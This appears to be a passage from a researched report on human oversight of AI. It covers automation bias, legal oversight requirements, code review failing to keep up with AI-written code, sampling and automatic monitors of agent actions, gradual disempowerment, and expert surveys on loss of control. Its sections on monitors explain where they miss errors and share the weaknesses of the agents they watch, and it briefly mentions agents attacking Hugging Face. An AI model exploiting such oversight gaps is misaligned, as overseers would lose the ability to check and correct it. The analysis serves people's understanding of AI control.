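These experiments measure how well people and AI perform a task, not whether people stay in control. A person who doesn't make a diagnosis more accurate may still be able to stop a faulty system or explain a decision to a patient. But she can do either only if she notices that something is wrong, and the research on automation bias suggests that she often won't.

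### When the law requires a human

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and official guidance documents that called for human oversight of algorithms used by governments. He found that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable because a human is supposedly watching.

In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that if a score may only confirm what a judge would have decided anyway, there is no reason to use it. To improve sentences, a score has to change some of them, and then the judge's discretion is a weaker safeguard than the court assumed.

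Oversight rules can also shift the blame. If the AI misses a tumour and the radiologist signs the report, she looks responsible, although the managers chose the software and decided how many scans she had to read in an hour. Green would require a government agency, before using an algorithm, to show evidence that it suits its purpose and that the proposed human checks work. The public would then have to review and approve that evidence.

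Green's evidence comes mostly from older programs that produce a score or a prediction, and he may be too pessimistic about imperfect overseers. Where the choice is between a person with AI and a person without it, both analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people did better overall with AI. But Green's main point still holds, because a law that simply requires a human doesn't establish that the human makes any difference.

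The European Union's AI Act goes further than many of the policies he criticises. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

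Awareness of automation bias is the weakest of these requirements, because people still show the bias after training. The duty to design a system for oversight is more promising. For example, a developer could make the radiologist record her own opinion before she sees the AI's.

### More work than anyone can read

The best evidence on oversight at scale comes from software, where AI now writes much of the code. Alphabet has reported that AI generates half of the new code at Google. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A typical engineer there was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic expects human review to slow AI development if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

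*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied code review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. They reached that goal in the tenth month. The study followed 802 developers until April 2026, when the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025 and AI was writing about 90% of them. The number of people reviewing changes had grown only 1.5-fold.

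| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes roughly tripled, so about nine times as many went through without human review. Humans approved about half of all changes without commenting. Some of those reviewers may have read carefully and found nothing to say, but the typical reviewer approved twice as many changes a month without comment and wrote no more comments than before.

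Code quality didn't obviously suffer. Engineers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and AI-written changes didn't lead to a surge in repairs over the following two weeks. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures would miss slower damage, such as code that nobody can maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and set no limits on spending, so other companies may not see the same results.

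Public software projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people accounted for it. Among people who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate had been only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI can't fully explain why it is so low.

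*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that people closed most changes made jointly by humans and AI agents in open-source projects without any explicit review. Changes from people with little stake in a project got through faster, and with less scrutiny, than changes from its core members. By contrast, when He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month at one company, AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review than the others. Reviewers there had too much to read, but they don't seem to have been more lenient towards AI.

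Many people still supervise AI closely. Anthropic has reported that most of its employees felt they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which the company's coding agent typically worked for about 45 seconds without human intervention. Its longest stretches of uninterrupted work had nearly doubled in three months, to more than 45 minutes.

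But people can't approve every action at the largest scale. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, and that they made more than a billion decisions that month. If each person approved one decision every ten seconds for eight hours a day, with no days off, Anthropic would need about 11,000 people to approve them all. The company says Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that "leads" means the AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises.

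### Checking 200 actions out of 10,000

A company that can't check everything can check a sample. Suppose its agents take 10,000 actions a day, ten of them serious errors, and a supervisor checks 200 actions at random and recognises every error she sees. She sees 2% of the actions, so on average she catches 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 errors a day, or one of the fifty that the agents make every five days. Her chance of catching at least one on any given day is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

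Random checks are more useful for measuring errors than for stopping them. Over thirty days, her 6,000 checks should turn up about six errors, enough to show that the rate is nearer to one in a thousand than one in a hundred. Her managers can use that estimate to decide what the agents may do, but it doesn't help anyone harmed by the 294 or so errors that the checks miss.

She could instead have an automatic monitor score all 10,000 actions and send her the 200 most suspicious, rather than choosing 200 at random. If those included eight of the ten errors, she could catch eight a day with the same amount of work, forty times as many as before. The company could also require her approval for the few actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting records.

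Anthropic already does something like this. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an automatic monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out, and that in August it blocked more than 21,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system checks the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, of which about 50 reach a person.

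This is much better than random checks, as long as the monitor is good. In the example, the supervisor would see 24 harmless actions for every error, which would make it easy to stop paying attention. She would never see the two errors the monitor missed. If she also checked 20 of the remaining 9,800 actions at random each day, she would find one of those errors about every 245 days, so she would learn very slowly how much the monitor was missing.

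The monitor may also share the weaknesses of the agents it watches. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues had an AI from a different family audit their agents' work, but warn that models from different families may still make similar errors. Anthropic's automated code reviewer also has a mixed record. The company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. Its engineers had missed those bugs, so this is an improvement, but the reviewer would still have missed about two-thirds of them.

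### Losing influence without a rebellion

When the software company asked for more output, the share of work that people reviewed fell, though the company never intended this. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) fear that something similar could happen to whole societies. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over their future without any AI rebelling or any sudden jump in what AI can do.

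Kulveit and colleagues begin with two reasons that governments and markets serve people. The first is that people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. The second is that governments and companies need people as workers, taxpayers and customers. The researchers think we easily overlook the second reason because we have never seen a society without it. If AI does most of the work, strikes put little pressure on employers, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want.

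About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the US economy. People influence what companies produce by spending their wages. If companies replaced workers with AI, most people would lose the income that gives them this influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild version, in which people live comfortably on investments or state payments while machines make more and more of the economic decisions. In the severe version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

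Competition drives the process, as in Gwern's argument about why tools become agents. Companies that profit from AI can also use their money to influence politicians and public opinion. This could happen even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks, so Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems isn't enough. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this outcome.

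In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such accounts treat technology as if it developed by itself and society merely adapted. In his view, the many feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe all make the problem worse. He expects some feedback loops to counteract it, as people who see their influence shrinking organise, protest and elect politicians who promise to stop it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people can decline to walk through. But he also thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

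The March Quinnipiac poll offers some support to both sides. Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community by 65% to 24%, and 80% wouldn't take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor. That looks like the resistance Jedlička expects. But 51% had used AI to research topics that interested them, while only 21% thought they could trust its information at least most of the time. People who adopt a technology for its convenience despite distrusting it are behaving much as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

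Kulveit and colleagues explain convincingly why people would hand over decisions, even if AI has no goals of its own. They are less convincing about why people couldn't take those decisions back. The software company could restore human review next week if it accepted slower work, but a country that had stopped training radiologists ten years earlier would find it much harder. Jedlička shows that resistance is likely, but not that it would succeed. Defenders of AI as a normal technology would add that businesses have their own reasons to keep control.

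### Which humans?

When an AI company says that humans remain in control, it mostly means its own staff. Jedlička writes that the seven biggest American technology companies and a handful of others control leading AI research, with support from banks and government agencies. His list is rough, since it includes Apple and Tesla but treats OpenAI mainly as something other companies funded. Still, few people would dispute that a small number of firms make the main decisions.

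This helps in an emergency, because a few executives can halt a training run quickly. But it also means that keeping AI under human control and keeping power widely shared are different aims. Rulers and company directors have always needed thousands of people to carry out their orders, and some of those people could refuse. A workforce of perfectly obedient AI agents would remove that check, giving the people at the top more control than anyone has had before and leaving everyone else with less.

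Kulveit and colleagues mention this danger but concentrate on power passing to the AI systems themselves. The difference matters a great deal for deciding how to respond, though it may not matter much to someone who has lost her job and influence. Better alignment could keep power from passing to machines, but it might strengthen the few people who give the machines orders.

In the March poll, 74% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 76% thought businesses were not open enough about how they use it. In September, OpenAI wrote that the decision whether to let AI take over its own development must depend on "informed democratic choices" and on preserving human control, but voters have had few opportunities to make such choices.

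Green's proposal for government agencies could be a model for companies. A company would have to publish evidence that an AI system is suitable and that the human checks on it work, then get public approval before using the system in important decisions. That would be slow, and companies would object to revealing so much to their rivals. Anthropic has taken a much smaller step by promising to regularly publish figures on its agents and how it monitors them, although it still decides what to count.

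## Do AI experts think control could be lost?

Many AI researchers think humans could lose control of AI, but they disagree widely about how likely this is. In a December 2024 survey, about half gave at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently powerless. When the same organisation asked researchers this question in 2023, their answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

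An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, but no such records exist for advanced AI. These surveys therefore collect judgements, and the results depend a good deal on who answers and exactly what they are asked.

### Four surveys since 2016

Experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave about a one in three chance that advanced machine intelligence would turn out badly (Müller and Bostrom, 2025, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*). Müller and Bostrom wrote to the 100 most cited people in the field, warning that the results would reflect researchers' real views only if nearly everybody replied, and no later survey has come close to that response rate.

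The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It invites researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers those of 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts published the fourth, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio gives its main figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

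| Survey | Researchers invited | Replies | Median chance of a catastrophic outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | 5% |
| October 2023 | About 20,000 | 2,778 (15%) | 5% |
| December 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 counted | 10% |

The 2016 figure is for "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example. The other two are for AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That includes futures in which everyone survives but people never again have a say in what happens, as well as extinction through misuse, such as somebody using AI to design a virus. So the figures aren't direct estimates of the chance that AI escapes control.

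News coverage left out much of this. Headlines about the 2023 results all said roughly that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. This leaves out disempowerment and suggests that researchers agreed on 5%, which was only the median, or middle answer. The mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), because a minority gave very high numbers. For example, five researchers who answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63% would produce the same median and mean, even though only one of them answered 5%.

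### The question about control

In 2023, AI Impacts gave randomly chosen groups of researchers different versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5% for both the general version and one that asked only about the next hundred years. It was 10% for the version that asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI.

Taken literally, these answers can't all be right. A catastrophe caused by uncontrollable AI is one kind of AI catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than AI catastrophe overall. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause made the disaster easier to picture, which made it seem more probable. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more.

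This should make us careful about the newer survey's most quoted finding, that the median on the general question doubled from 5% to 10% in little more than a year. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so the median tends to jump between them. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts combined all three versions in 2024, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%. If 2% of respondents had said 5% instead of 10%, the combined median would have fallen below 10%. The mean on the general question rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%, so concern probably grew, but it didn't double.

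Some critics also doubt that people who say 5% mean one in twenty. Someone who thinks a disaster is barely conceivable may write down a small round number when one in a million would be closer to her view. That could explain some of the low answers, but not those of the 26% of respondents in 2024 who gave a chance of at least one in four.

### Dates that move by decades

The wording of a question matters even more for dates. Some survey respondents forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, defined as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when machines could take over every occupation. The two should happen at about the same time, since occupations are made up of tasks. But the 2023 forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. In the 2024 survey,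 the dates were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. They also found a gap between two ways of asking about timing. People who had to name a year for a given probability put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while people who had to give a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

The forecasts are also unstable. Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved only from 2061 to 2060. Over the next year, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it moved 13 years closer. Researchers seem to have been about as surprised as everyone else. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and may know little about the economics and politics that also affect what happens.

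A Forecasting Research Institute panel, which asks experts for specific predictions and checks them afterwards, gave later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050. "Superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, said 2047. The institute's definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. But high-level machine intelligence must handle physical work too, and AI Impacts' respondents expected it eight years sooner than the panel's experts expected AGI.

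Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of the 103 AI researchers surveyed by the website Cybernews in early October 2026 said AGI already exists. They were using a looser definition of AGI, a system that does a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. More than half of the respondents thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

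### The nine in ten who didn't reply

Only one in ten of the researchers invited to take the 2024 survey answered it, and 51% of those who did put the risk at 10% or more. If everyone who didn't answer would have put it below 10%, the share among all invited researchers would be about 5%. If they would all have put it at 10% or more, the share would be about 95%. These figures alone can't narrow that range, so how well the 51% represents the whole group depends on whether the people who replied resemble those who didn't.

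A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that AI experts don't think control could be lost. The reader argued that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the risks, so they may never have opened the survey.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a detailed reply, based on the 2023 survey. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents were paid. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had given the subject little or no thought, the median risk estimate was 5%, the same as for everyone. People with a first degree from Asia were less likely than average to reply and gave higher risk estimates when they did, which would make the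 published figure too low.

The reply refutes the idea that a few committed worriers produced the result. It is weaker against the reader's actual point, because someone who thinks all talk of AI's future is a waste of time may delete even a vague invitation. AI Impacts knows of a few people who declined to take part because of their opinions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys may also attract researchers who are unusually optimistic about what the field can achieve. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts finds respondents through their publications and those companies publish less than they used to.

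Results can be much more skewed when no one tries to balance the sample. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, organisers asked the audience a question adapted from AI Impacts' general one. The mean answer was 50.5%, and the median was in the 40–60% band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap from AI Impacts' results partly to the kind of people who attend such an event, though the question also differed slightly and two years of rapid progress had passed.

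*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk, another group with a particular interest in the subject. They included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers. Of 826 people invited directly or nominated by colleagues, 163 completed the survey. The other 109 presumably came through professional networks or a public sign-up form. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports their estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years unless there are more safeguards. This figure doesn't measure the same thing as AI Impacts' 10%. Here "catastrophic" meant over a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a large enough cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

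*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports the result of asking 241 models from 33 developers the same question in AI Impacts' wording. The models learned from human writing, including many articles about the survey, so their answers are not inside information.

### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent?

Estimates by well-known individuals who have thought about the subject for years are even further apart. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects several estimates of "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Yann LeCun's is 0%, Geoffrey Hinton's is about 50%, and Roman Yampolskiy's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's are close to 100%.

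Experts also disagree about whether AI is just a tool. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts and found two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool and gives a low probability of disaster, while the other sees it as an uncontrollable agent and gives a high one.

Field also found that many machine learning experts had had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and that those who knew least about these concepts worried least. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry more, or because people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it than people who find it silly. A survey taken at a single moment can't separate the two explanations. AI Impacts' results are weak evidence against the first, since respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same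 median risk as the rest.

Some sceptics know the arguments for concern well. LeCun knows the argument that AI would seek power but rejects it because he thinks a drive to dominate is a product of evolution. Narayanan and Kapoor have read the safety literature closely, but they regard AI as a normal technology and expect ordinary engineering controls to work.

Another sceptical argument concerns how fast AI will improve. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) discusses systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which proposes and tests changes to its own code and can get better at making further changes. The essay accepts these results but points out that they don't by themselves show that general intelligence will keep improving itself at an accelerating rate. The distinction is reasonable, because a program may run out of easy improvements to its own code, or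 may still have to wait as long as before for chips and experiments.

AI researchers in general are undecided about whether AI will cause an intelligence explosion. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave an even chance that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Yet the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession two years after high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance thirty years after, so most expected something slower than a sudden explosion. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) mostly described an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automating AI research, but they differed widely over when it would come and how fast it would be. Many also expected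 the leading laboratories to keep their most capable models for internal use, in which case outsiders might not know that it had begun.

Estimates at either end of the range are hard to defend. Someone who is 99% sure of catastrophe has to be confident that no method of control will work, including methods nobody has invented yet. Putting the risk at zero takes similar confidence that no system anyone ever builds will cause a catastrophe.

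### What worries researchers most

Loss of control isn't most AI researchers' top worry. In its 2024 survey, AI Impacts listed things that might happen over the next thirty years and asked researchers how much concern each deserved.

| Possible development | Researchers who thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% |
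| AI manipulates public opinion on a large scale | 77% |
| Dangerous groups get powerful tools, authoritarian governments control their populations, or inequality grows | 69–72% each |
| A powerful AI has badly set goals | 46% |

Like the public, the researchers put misuse ahead of machines acting on their own. But nearly half of them thought an AI with the wrong goals deserved serious concern, a risk that critics still describe as science fiction.

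In a different survey, just 3% of more than 4,000 AI specialists named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern, according to Portfolio. But someone could give catastrophe a 10% chance and still name deepfakes, because she sees them every week. The survey's larger sample doesn't by itself make it a better guide to the profession, since only about 4% of the people contacted responded, according to AI Impacts.

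Many respondents were uncertain, and worry about catastrophe often went together with hope. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good one.

Researchers also disagree about what to do. In 2024, AI Impacts asked them which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic. Faster and slower each got 34%, while 29% chose the current pace. They agreed much more about safety research, with 72% wanting more of it.

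These answers date from before AI agents broke into real companies in the summer of 2026. The Cybernews survey is more recent, and almost 40% of its respondents wanted the development of the most advanced systems to slow down. 30.4% found it very plausible that an AI that can improve itself might pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible and 7.8% not at all plausible. But people can call a risk plausible without thinking it likely, and a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of nearly ten points. We therefore can't tell from this result whether concern has risen sharply since 2024 or hardly at all.

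### Experts expect more from AI than the public does

In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked American adults and AI experts what effect AI would have on the United States over the next twenty years. According to Portfolio, 56% of the experts expected it to be positive, compared with 17% of the public.

This is the largest gap between experts and the public in any of these surveys. But Pew asked about AI's overall effect, so the answers don't show that experts think humans will stay in control. An expert who expects cheaper medicine and faster science but also sees a 10% chance of permanent disaster could honestly answer "positive". Experts may also answer more favorably because they tend to like their subject and many earn their living from it.

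The public fears AI more than experts do but expects it to progress less. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, members of the public predicted less progress than the experts on 71% of the questions. The median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. Expecting less progress but a worse result is odd, unless people are thinking mainly of harms that don't need much progress, such as lost jobs and fake videos.

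The panel's experts expect much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. The experts also disagree with each other. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that a quarter of them see an 81% chance that by 2040 AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famously hard questions in mathematics, while another quarter see a 30% chance.

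Discussion doesn't necessarily lead experts to agree. In an earlier forecasting tournament run by the institute, AI specialists and trained forecasters still disagreed about the risk of extinction. It is unclear which group to believe. The forecasters have a better record, but they earned it by forecasting elections and wars, where predictions can soon be checked. The specialists know the technology but may have gone into the field because they were already worried.

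The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, asked many of its questions separately for different scenarios of AI progress. This helps show whether two people disagree about how fast AI will improve or about how dangerous a given level of AI would be, whereas a single figure for p(doom) mixes the two.

### "Experts agree that AI will kill everyone"

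In 2024, 49% of respondents to AI Impacts' survey put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment below 10%. Even those who put it at 30% or 40% thought it probably wouldn't happen.

The claim spread in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment, agreed and put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Both said "could", but many retellings presented a warning of a 10% chance as a prediction.

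Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", as The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports. The interviewees know more than most people about the newest systems, but SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* points out that Palisade itself calls the sample unrepresentative. It approached people through its own contacts, those who accepted were mostly people with something to say, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to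 be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her salary.

Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. His 10% needn't be a retreat from the 50% in *The Economics of p(doom)*, because the two figures cover different periods, and a probability tells people very little without its period. If the risk were 10% in every decade, the total would pass 50% after about 66 years, though there is no reason to think the risk would stay constant.

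### "No serious expert worries about this"

The opposite claim, that no experts are worried, is also wrong. Of the 1,489 researchers who answered AI Impacts' extinction questions in 2024, about 760 gave at least a 10% chance, and they have published at leading conferences. About nine in ten of the researchers contacted didn't reply, which makes it hard to say what share of experts are worried, but the claim is false however the others would have answered.

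Some of these experts are prominent. Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, signed a public statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he now saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

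The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supported the sceptical view that control is not about to be lost. It judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the abilities needed for the severe kind of loss of control, but it still treated the possibility as a proper subject for scientific review. Neither side can treat the report as a vote of its hundred or so experts because, according to its disclaimer, it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual who worked on it, including its chair, Bengio. Its evidence also stops in December 2025, seven months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

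## What changes people's minds about AI risk?

A single article or talk about the dangers of AI can make people more worried, but usually only a little, and researchers have mostly measured the effect immediately afterwards. Several of these studies grew out of a disagreement among people who want tighter rules for AI over whether warnings of human extinction help or hurt their cause.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

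*Big bang, low bar* recounts how the editors of *Nature* urged people in 2023 to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, all AI researchers, made the case at length in the magazine *Noema*. They thought extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, partly because AI systems depend on people for electricity and chips. But they objected mainly because governments pass only so many laws a year, funding is limited, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. If extinction becomes a global priority, they argued, surveillance, disinformation and the effects on workers will get less legislation, funding and attention. They didn't want research on extreme risks to stop.

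O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, wrote that the voluntary commitments the White House negotiated with AI companies covered only models more powerful than any then in use. Sam Altman's testimony to Congress won praise from both parties, but O'Shaughnessy thought he avoided difficult questions about the products OpenAI was already selling.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people, all but 1,500 of them American. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone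 the same across groups. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, and how much those outcomes would matter.

The table compares people who read headlines about extinction with the control group. If those headlines distracted people from present harms, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative.

| What people rated | February or May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
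| AI's capability of causing a catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 (could be chance) |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | +0.36 (could be chance) | +0.07 (could be chance) |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (could be chance) |

Only one number, −0.42, is negative, and that effect did not reappear in the larger June experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. With that many tests at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look like real effects even if the headlines did nothing. After they adjusted for this, the −0.42 narrowly missed the threshold. In June, people rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

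This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make the public forget about bias or lost jobs. It hardly addresses the complaint about laws and money, because a survey respondent can rate both dangers 8 out of 10, while a legislature that spends its spring on one bill may not get to the other. The experiments also didn't test years of repeated coverage. Hoes made a weaker claim than the article's title when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present ones.

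In late 2021, an earlier experiment that didn't mention extinction, two political scientists and a think tank emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States, sending each one of six messages at random. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, report that expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, compared with a plain message about the think tank. Engagement meant clicking on a link, or registering for or attending an online seminar. These increases are relative, so if 3% of legislators had responded to the plain message, about 4% would have responded to the stories.

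*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) found that messages about social and ethical harms got legislators' attention as well as messages about economic competition did. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police arrested after a faulty facial-recognition match. So a story about a present harm can get a legislator's attention, but we don't know how it would compare with a story about extinction.

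The House of Lords has told policymakers not to let exaggerated fears about existential risk distract them from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The European Union has made rules for both kinds of risk, but it has postponed the AI Act's requirements for hiring software. A critic might see the delay as an example of such distraction, though governments have many other reasons to postpone a law.

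### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics also accuse AI companies of talking about extinction because it is good for business. The Wire Science suggested that a company gives up far less by discussing a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harm its products already do. A product that might end the world also sounds powerful. Licences for advanced AI, which Altman proposed to Congress, would be harder for small competitors to afford.

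Internal messages in which executives laughed at the dangers they described in public would be strong evidence that AI companies' warnings are insincere. So would a pattern of companies issuing warnings just before they raise money, or supporting rules that burden their rivals while lobbying against rules that would burden them. O'Shaughnessy's account of the White House commitments is weak evidence of the last kind. The scope of the commitments matched what OpenAI had lobbied for, but a company that sincerely feared its future models would also ask for rules about future models.

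In 2026 OpenAI twice paused training and shelved a model it had planned to sell. These decisions were expensive, which counts against the charge that warnings about AI risk are marketing. A cynic can reply that pauses are good publicity too, but if selling a model and withholding it both count as marketing, no behaviour could disprove the charge. The charge also can't explain warnings from people with no AI to sell.

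Even proof of a selfish motive wouldn't make the warnings false. Companies that make smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Companies can also profit from saying their products are safe, as tobacco companies did for decades. When a company gains from a claim, that is a reason to look for independent evidence, which may support the claim or contradict it.

### Humanlike words and alarming articles

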